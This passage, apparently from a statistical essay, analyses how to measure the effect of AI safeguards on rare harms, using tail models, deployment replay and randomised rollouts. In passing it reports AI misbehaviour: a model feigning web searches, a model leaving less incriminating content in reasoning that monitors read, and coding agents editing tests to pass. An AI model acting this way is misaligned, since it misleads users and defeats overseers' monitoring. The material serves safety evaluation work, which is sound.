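With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, the two measured quantiles are 150 and 212, and an index of 2 gives the correct value, 454. The index is estimated in a similar way, by subtracting a lower observed value from the highest ones before taking logarithms.

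However, Yu and colleagues assume that the recorded characteristics account for every common cause of treatment and outcome. So do Deuber and colleagues, who studied how college affects wages, and Li and Castro-Camilo, who studied extreme rainfall in the Austrian Alps. In *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, Wang (2026) weights observations by recorded characteristics and lets the effect on extreme outcomes vary with them. None of these methods removes the bias from an incident that put pressure on the developer but is missing from the log.

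For logs without an instrument, *Extreme Changes in Changes* (Sasaki and Wang, 2023) adapts the changes-in-changes method to the tail. Sasaki and Wang recommend their version for extreme quantiles and the ordinary one for middle quantiles. A temporary spike in the covered cells would still bias the estimate, because both versions make causal assumptions about the same comparison.

Extrapolating from compliers also does not recover the tail for always-covered cells, which an incident would have covered anyway. Suppose that without the filter, 5% of each group has rates above 50 per 100,000, but the tail index is 2 for compliers and 1.5 for always-covered cells. An always-covered cell is then ten times as likely as a complier to exceed 5,000 per 100,000. This ratio grows at higher thresholds, so compliers become a worse guide to the tail of all cells.

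### A harm rate cannot exceed 1

A Pareto tail has no upper limit, but a harm rate cannot exceed 1 (100,000 per 100,000), so the Pareto shape can only approximate harm rates over part of their range.

The power-law approximation can be good enough for rare harms. With a 0.95 quantile of 50 per 100,000 and a tail index of 2, it puts about one cell in 80 million above the maximum possible rate of 100,000 per 100,000. For common harms, such as Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, it quickly fails. If the 0.95 quantile across a set of image tools were 20,000 per 100,000, a tail index of 2 would put the 0.999 quantile at an impossible 141,000 per 100,000.

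Li and Castro-Camilo use a more flexible shape, the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$F^{-1}(q) = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{1-q}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail with index $1/\xi$, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at $u - \sigma/\xi$. With $u = 20{,}000$, $p = 0.05$, $\sigma = 15{,}000$ and $\xi = -0.2$, the tail ends at 95,000 and the 0.999 quantile is about 61,000. The formula does not guarantee an endpoint below 100,000, so the analyst has to check or impose that limit.

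Another option is to model the number of harmful outputs in each cell. The limit is then the cell's traffic, which is rarely a constraint. But counts depend on a product's size as well as its risk. A product with a million messages and a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 produces 100 harmful outputs, while one with 10,000 messages and a rate of 500 per 100,000 produces 50. The tail of the counts would therefore consist mostly of the largest products. Counts are useful for finding where most of a developer's harmful outputs come from, but not for finding its riskiest products.

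A Pareto tail suits severity better when severity is measured in a natural unit with no practical ceiling, such as money lost or people affected, than when it is rated from "minor" to "severe". Comparing severity can also mislead when the safeguard changes which incidents happen. For example, a filter that prevented half of all mild incidents and no severe ones would raise the typical severity of the remaining incidents without making any of them worse.

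A third approach is to transform each rate so that it can take any value, extrapolate on the new scale, and convert the result back. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn a probability $p$ into the score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

They assume that the logarithm of the share of cases above a score falls linearly as the score rises. Converting a score back to a rate always gives a number between 0 and 1.

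The table shows the Pareto formula and the straight line applied to the same invented harm rates, with the two matched at the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles.

| Quantile | Pareto tail, index 2 | Straight line in $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 112 | 112 |
| 0.999 | 354 | 306 |
| 0.999999 | 11,200 | 2,800 |
| 0.999999999 | 354,000 (impossible) | 10,900 |

*Harmful outputs per 100,000 messages.*

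At the 0.999 quantile, the two differ by less than the noise in a log of 1,000 cells, so an analyst could not use that log to tell which one is right. At the one-in-a-million level, they differ by a factor of four. The transformation enforces the limit, but the analyst still chooses the shape of the tail.

### The average effect beyond a quantile

A developer may not need the effect at one extreme point. Chen and Yen (2021), in *Estimations of the Conditional Tail Average Treatment Effect*, study the difference between the average outcomes beyond a quantile with and without treatment. They define it for the lowest outcomes. For the worst harm rates, the equivalent is

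$$\frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 \big[F_1^{-1}(u) - F_0^{-1}(u)\big]\,du,$$

which is the average of all the quantile treatment effects above $q$.

In a Pareto tail with index $\alpha$, the average beyond a quantile is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the quantile. In the earlier example, the 0.95 quantile is 50 per 100,000 with and without the filter, and the tail index is 2 with it and 1.5 without it. The worst 5% of cells therefore average 100 per 100,000 with the filter and 150 without it. The filter lowers the average beyond the 0.95 quantile by 50 per 100,000 without changing the quantile itself.

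When cells have equal traffic, multiplying the tail average by the traffic of the worst cells gives the number of harmful outputs they produce. This requires averaging raw rates, because an average of their logarithms would not give a number of outputs. Chen and Yen also connect tail averages to rankings of whole distributions. For harm, this means that a filter that lowers the average beyond every quantile is better by any measure that counts each further rise in a cell's rate as at least as bad as the last.

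Quantile regression estimates a quantile by minimising a loss function, but statisticians know of no such function for the tail average alone. Chen and Yen therefore use a loss function that estimates the quantile and the tail average together, and they weight the observations so that the result describes compliers.

They also studied the job-training experiment and averaged the effects within intervals of quantiles. For women, the average effect on earnings was significantly positive in all eight intervals. For men, it was significantly positive only above the 0.6 quantile. Near the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles, the men's averages were significant although some of the individual quantile effects were not. Averaging can therefore detect an effect when the estimates at individual quantiles are too noisy.

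Averaging helps less when the tail is very heavy. A Pareto distribution with a tail index below 2 has infinite variance. Harm rates can't exceed 1, so their variance is finite, but one or two extreme cells could still determine the average of the worst 50. With a tail index of 1 or less, the Pareto mean is also infinite, and the average for real harm rates depends mostly on the shape of the tail near a rate of 1.

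### Forecasting a model's rare behaviour

AI researchers have used extreme-value theory to forecast how a model will behave on far more queries than they can test. They study the distribution across queries of the probability that a reply is harmful. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each query in a small test set and calculate the scores $\psi$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

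$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ and solving for the score gives $-(\log n + b)/a$. One query in $n$ should exceed this score, so it is the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries.

The queries in their main tests asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The researchers mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to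 all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

Later tests on real prompts were less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

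They attribute such errors to chance, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of query missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If ordinary prompts carry no information about the dangerous ones, no line fitted to the million test scores could reveal them.

Schwarzer and Niekum also note that safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. Likewise, a filter that halves every cell's harm rate halves the 0.999 quantile but leaves the tail index the same, so an analyst who compared only the indices would miss the effect.

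The proposed remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game about guarding a password and about 14 in a maze with rare traps. It also lowered the worst-case risk, partly because the training blocked changes that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk.

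### Harm probabilities for single queries

These forecasts need the probability of a harmful reply to each query, which takes many samples to measure directly when such replies are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The researchers draw replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

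With this method they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Such low probabilities matter because people repeat requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

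The researchers also had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards, and some rewrites changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people ask for the same thing.

To get from single queries to a deployment, the researchers use the fact that, if queries are independent,

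$$P(\text{riskiest of } n \text{ queries} > \tau) = 1 - P(\text{one query} \le \tau)^n.$$

If one query in 10,000 exceeds $\tau$, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 queries will. Predictions from 30% of the rewritten requests closely matched the results for the other 70%. This is an easy test because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and probably contained other versions of the same requests.

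The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on a language model to judge which replies are harmful. Ordinary sampling could confirm the estimates only for harms that were not too rare.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events with a different form of importance sampling. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. After training an altered model to sample from, they used 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, and 95% of the estimates for those events were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of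 the true probability. Because the events had to have known probabilities, many were simple, such as whether certain words appeared in the output. The tests do not show how well the method would measure a harm that takes judgement to identify.

### Why a forecast is not the effect of a rollout

Jones and colleagues' forecasts and the probabilities for single queries both describe how one fixed model responds to a given set of queries, so neither measures the effect of a rollout. Testing an old and a new model on the same queries would compare the two without the timing problem, but it would leave out how users changed their requests after the rollout. It would also miss safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that blocks replies, unless the researchers tested the whole system.

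A developer could instead forecast the worst case before an incident and compare the forecast with what happens after a rollout. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. An incident can break that assumption, for example if users learn a new evasion trick from it. Harm could then exceed the forecast because of the new queries even if the safeguard worked, or fall below it because the trick stopped working by itself.

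The amount of traffic matters too, because the riskiest of many queries tends to be worse than the riskiest of a few. With a tail index of 2, the harm rate exceeded by one query in $n$ falls by 29% when $n$ halves. A safeguard that drove away half the users could therefore seem to improve the worst case even if the model responded to every query exactly as before.

The forecasts also concern the tail across queries rather than across cells. A query may have a one-in-three chance of producing a harmful reply while its cell has an ordinary harm rate, because hardly anyone sends that query. A cell can also reach the top 1% through thousands of queries that each carry a small risk. To convert query probabilities into cell harm rates, an analyst would need to know how often each cell received each kind of query, both with and without the safeguard. The log records only one of the two, and the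 other is again an unobserved potential outcome.

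## Would replaying conversations or randomising the rollout work better?

A developer can estimate the missing outcome by having a new model reply to past user conversations. It can also randomise which products get a safeguard first, so that harm doesn't influence the timing. Both require planning before the rollout, but they need fewer assumptions than methods that start from a finished log.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

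OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a language model grade the replies. The share that shows each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
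5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

This gives a forecast. To estimate the new model's effect, an analyst also needs the old model's replies to the same messages. If $r(X \to Y)$ is the harm rate when model $X$ replies to conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, the effect on the next reply is

$$r(\text{new} \to \text{old}) - r(\text{old} \to \text{old}).$$

The incident that prompted the new model cannot bias this difference, because both models receive the same messages. Suppose an evasion trick appears in 1% of last week's conversations and works on both models 10% of the time. Last week's log then contains 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages. If the trick stops circulating before the new model launches, next week's log will contain almost none, and an analyst who compares the two weeks will wrongly attribute the whole fall to the new model. If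 the analyst instead replays last week's conversations, both models produce 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages, and the analyst correctly finds no effect.

Replay can also show which cells changed, because an analyst can run each cell's conversations through both models and estimate both of that cell's potential outcomes. Even a large randomised experiment cannot do this. In the ten-cell table at the start, replay would show that retraining fixed cell J and damaged cell B. When harm is rare, these estimates need many replies per cell. Generating several replies to each message removes some of the noise, but not the noise from sampling only some of the cell's conversations.

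### Why the old model has to reply again

Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's recorded rate would take fewer resources, but it can mislead, as Williams and colleagues' figures for harassment show.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 56.0 | 63.4 | +13% |
| Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations | 37.6 | 36.5 | −3% |

*Replies containing harassment, per 100,000.*

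The simulation understated harassment for both models. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated 36.5 with GPT-5.2's recorded 56.0 would suggest a 35% cut, most of which comes from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation's error affects both models by the same factor, comparing their simulated rates cancels it.

Rerunning the old model matters even more if the analyst replays only conversations that went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying past cases of misbehaviour with new safeguards, and notes that randomness can keep a replay from repeating the bad action. Suppose the old set-up misbehaves in 40 of 100 such cases when it runs again, and the new one in 30. Without the rerun of the old set-up, the new safeguards would seem to prevent 70% of the misbehaviour, when they actually prevent 25%. The difference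 is due to regression to the mean, which occurs whenever someone picks conversations for their bad outcomes.

### How accurate were OpenAI's forecasts?

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. They registered these forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates.

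OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, 13 of 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

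Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. A developer cannot know in advance which categories will change, so this advantage is hard to use.

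In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues' forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by only a factor of three. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and say that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

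That remaining error comes from changes in the conversations. The same model, GPT-5.4, had rates in one category that differed by a factor of about 2.5 depending on whether it replied to conversations from its own deployment or from GPT-5.2's. This difference is a flaw in a forecast, but it also shows how wrong a before-and-after estimate of a new model's effect could be. Rates also changed from week to week during a single release, and in the typical category they changed more than they did between one release and the next. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's instructions in those weeks, so users did not cause all of the weekly change.

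The accuracy figures don't directly measure how well replay estimates a model's effect. The real rates after a release also reflect changes in what users ask, so a correct estimate of that effect could still differ from them.

### How rare a harm can replay measure?

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In its example, a failure happens once in ten million conversations, so a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the threshold was about 1 in 35,000, because Williams and colleagues assumed their search would reliably find only behaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations.

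Researchers outside OpenAI have to use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

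WildChat does worst on misbehaviour tied to longer tasks with tools, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in other categories. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages. An outside researcher could still use WildChat to compare an old and a new model on ordinary questions, but would learn little about the long conversations in which OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken.

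The published result closest to an effect estimate concerns coding agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on a matched set of tasks. The company cautions that its employees' work differs from customers' work.

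OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning, but the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the 53% could therefore reflect missed misbehaviour, much as retraining a model can lower a classifier's recall.

### What a single regenerated reply leaves out

Replay cannot show what a user would do next, because the user never sees the regenerated reply. For example, OpenAI lets users affected by GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter cybersecurity safeguards retry their prompts on less capable models. A replay would record only the refusal, even if the user then got a harmful answer from one of those models.

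Harm that builds up over many messages is also difficult to replay, because the old model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 conversations with the old model, ten become dangerous and two of those end in a harmful reply. With the new model, only four would become dangerous and a tenth of those would end in a harmful reply, so harmful endings would fall by 80%, from 2 to 0.4. A replay starts from the ten conversations that became dangerous with the old model. The new model would reply harmfully in one of them instead of two, so the estimated cut is only 50%.

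Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary and tested forecasts of overall rates. For mental health, OpenAI separately tests Astra in long conversations with simulated users, because some problems may emerge only over many exchanges. Those tests are deliberately hard, so they do not show how often such problems occur in real traffic.

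Some safeguards rely on account information. Astra can be stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before replaying conversations, which protects privacy but would prevent these safeguards from working in the replay. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If people with harmful plans prefer temporary chats, the replay will miss some of the most harmful conversations.

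Replaying conversations also can't measure the effect of limits such as the one X placed on who could make images with Grok. That limit changed which requests arrived, and a replay reuses the old requests.

### Three ways to randomise a rollout

A randomised experiment captures everything that happens after the reply. The simplest version randomises the order of a staged rollout. If a developer can add a filter to only ten of 40 products each week, it can draw lots to decide the order. In the first week, apart from the filter, the ten covered products and the 30 waiting ones differ only by chance, and an incident that affects all 40 raises harm in both groups alike. The analyst can then compare any quantile of the two groups' harm rates without an instrumental variable or an assumption about ranks.

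Randomising the rollout order allows a comparison only until every product has the filter. A holdout group, a small random group that goes without the filter for longer, extends the comparison. This matters when users take weeks to find a way around the filter, since its effect in the first week may not last.

A developer can also switch a safeguard on and off in alternating periods. *Evaluating Dynamic Conditional Quantile Treatment Effects with Applications in Ridesharing* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) analyses two such experiments at the ride-hailing company Didi. One ran in a single city for two weeks in December 2021. It divided each day into 24 intervals, alternated the old and new ways of matching drivers with passengers, and varied the starting policy between days. The other used 48 intervals a day and randomly chose the starting policy for each of 12 regions.

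These experiments must account for carry-over from one period to the next. A driver whom Didi sends across the city is not available nearby half an hour later, and chatbot users blocked by a filter may wait and try again later. Suppose 100 new harmful requests arrive in every period, the filter blocks half of all harmful requests, and half of the blocked requests return in the next period. With alternating periods, 50 harmful requests succeed when the filter is on and 125 when it is off, an apparent cut of 60%. If the filter were always on, it would also block half of the returning requests, and about 67 would succeed in each period, compared with 100 if there were no filter, so the true cut is 33%. Longer periods reduce this error but leave fewer switches to compare.

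Li and colleagues estimate effects on quantiles of drivers' income, which few studies of such experiments do. They target a quantile of the whole day's total, which generally differs from the sum of the quantiles for each interval. They prove that the two are equal, conditional on factors the policy cannot affect, such as weather, under a model in which one hidden rank determines the outcome in every interval of the day. This model would poorly describe a chatbot on which an evasion trick spreads for two hours and then disappears.

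### How many messages does an experiment need?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the harm rate from $p_0$ = 1 in 10,000 to $p_1$ = 1 in 20,000. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

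messages. The experiment then compares about 47 harmful outputs with about 24.

This assumes perfect grading. With the classifier from the earlier example, whose false positives hide most of the fall, each group would need about 8.3 million messages.

The formula also treats every message as independent. A developer that randomises whole cells has to allow for differences between the cells' true rates. The table assumes that the standard deviation of these rates equals their mean, both with and without the safeguard.

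| Messages per cell | Cells needed per group | Messages needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 63 | 1.3 million |
| 200,000 | 42 | 8.4 million |
| Unlimited | 40 | Unlimited |

A developer with only 15 products in each group therefore could not reach 80% power by waiting for more messages. It would have to split products by region, which helps only if the regions' harm rates do not rise and fall together.

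Detecting tail effects takes far more cells. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of cells with harm rates above 100 per 100,000, each group needs about 2,300 independent cells, even if the analyst knows every cell's rate exactly. Randomising the rollout removes the bias that arises when rollouts follow incidents, but it doesn't make extreme cells more common.

### Randomising within an agent's run

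A single run of an AI agent can contain dozens of decisions, and a developer can randomise whether a safeguard is applied at each one. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, tested this on agents that handle customer orders, operate a simulated phone or write code. In the first two settings, the agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order. With probability one half, a stronger model reviews the proposal and can approve it, replace it or, in the customer-order setting, ask the customer for more information. Otherwise the action goes ahead without review.

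The random draw guarantees sequential randomisation, which an analyst of ordinary rollouts has to assume. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects:

- **One review, with later reviews still random.** Since the probability of review is known, comparing outcomes after reviewed and unreviewed proposals is enough. The method uses the history of the run only to reduce noise.
- **One review, with none afterwards.** Few runs show this directly. If ten more decisions follow, only about one run in 1,000 will have no further review. The method therefore assumes a particular form for how a review's effect depends on the run's history, and uses it to subtract the effects of later reviews.
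- **A policy of reviewing every action of one kind**, such as every cancellation, compared with never reviewing anything. This needs the same kind of assumption.

They checked the third estimate in the customer-service setting. They used 2,280 randomised runs of the small model GPT-5 nano to estimate the gain in task success from each of nine review policies. They then ran each policy 456 times to measure the gain directly. Both methods showed gains for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the first method's 95% confidence interval for eight of them.

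Broad averages hid some of the effects. On the simulated phone, reviewing actions that involved time and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For a tool in that group that constructs timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With 49 overlapping groups and no correction for multiple comparisons, some results like this would appear by chance, and Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming them in separate experiments.

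The coding test comes closest to measuring harm. After each failed attempt, the agent randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful message raised the share of runs with a detected violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the effect grows with repeated failure. If it does, a developer with a limited monitoring budget should focus on agents that are about to run out of attempts.

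All three estimands are averages. An analyst could apply them to the share of runs whose harm exceeds some level, and repeat this at many levels to get quantiles across runs. These quantiles would still not describe the worst products or regions. The method also assumes that one run does not affect another, which would be false for agents that edit the same files.

The probability of review can differ from one half and can depend on the agent's history, as long as the developer records the probability and it is never 0 or 1. For example, a developer could review risky actions 95% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time. Each risky action that was not reviewed would then count 20 times in the estimate, making it noisier.

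### Is it acceptable to delay a safeguard after an incident?

The obvious objection to these experiments is that they leave some people unprotected. After a death or a scandal, a developer would find it hard to defend having withheld a safeguard from some users to measure its effect. Road-safety researchers avoided control groups for the same reason.

The objection is weaker when the developer cannot cover everyone at once. If engineers need four weeks to add a filter to every product, some products will have to wait, and randomising the order need not make the average wait longer. However, a random order prevents the developer from deliberately protecting the riskiest products first. The developer could cover those immediately and randomise the rest, but would then learn nothing from the experiment about the cells most likely to be in the tail.

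It may also be unclear whether the safeguard helps. The strict filter in the control-function example reduced harm in most cells but raised the 0.99 quantile, and a developer that installed it everywhere at once might never have discovered that increase. Where some protection is clearly necessary, the developer can give every cell a basic safeguard and randomise only which cells get a second one, or compare two versions of the same safeguard.

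Suppose a developer has 100 cells with 100,000 messages a week each, and expects a filter to halve a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Under the same assumptions as the table, delaying the filter by three days in a random half of the cells gives almost exactly 80% power to detect the effect on the average rate. If the filter works, the delay causes about 107 extra harmful outputs. A week's delay would cause 250.

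A small holdout can lead to fewer harmful outputs when individual messages are close to independent. With 5% of traffic in the holdout, the developer needs about 6.4 million messages in total, but only about 320,000 of them go without the filter, compared with 470,000 when the groups are equal. The expected number of extra harmful outputs falls from about 24 to 16.

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on the harm. A developer might accept a hundred extra insulting replies to learn whether a filter works on billions of messages, but it should not accept a hundred replies that encourage suicide. For harm of that kind, it should apply the filter to everyone and rely on replaying conversations. With a short delay, the developer also measures the filter's effect only during the crisis, before users have had time to adapt, and the effect may be different a month later.

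### Using a random order as an instrument

Developers will not always keep to a random schedule. Suppose a developer assigns 500 cells to get a filter in week 1 and another 500 to get it in week 5, but a series of incidents leads the developer to give it to some of the second group early.

| First four weeks | Scheduled for week 1 | Scheduled for week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 96% | 36% |
| Harm rate above 100 per 100,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

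*Invented figures.*

Comparing cells by schedule instead of by actual coverage avoids the timing problem. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the effect of an early place in the schedule. If the schedule affects harm only through the filter, and an early place never delays the filter, dividing by the 60-point difference in coverage gives a fall of 2 points among compliers, the cells that have the filter if scheduled early but not if scheduled late. The 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9, so even this log of 1,000 cells would leave the tail effect uncertain.

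The lottery makes the schedule unrelated to hidden causes of harm, but the schedule could still affect harm in ways that don't involve the filter. For example, a team that knows its product is last might block some requests by hand while it waits. Keeping the schedule secret from product teams would help, as would recording any other measures they take.

The instrument is more useful when there are more possible rollout dates. If the developer draws each cell's date at random from an eight-week period, the number of days of coverage varies almost continuously, as a control function requires. An analyst could then compare cells that were under equal pressure but had the filter for different lengths of time. Cells that the developer covers immediately, regardless of their assigned date, would still provide no comparison.
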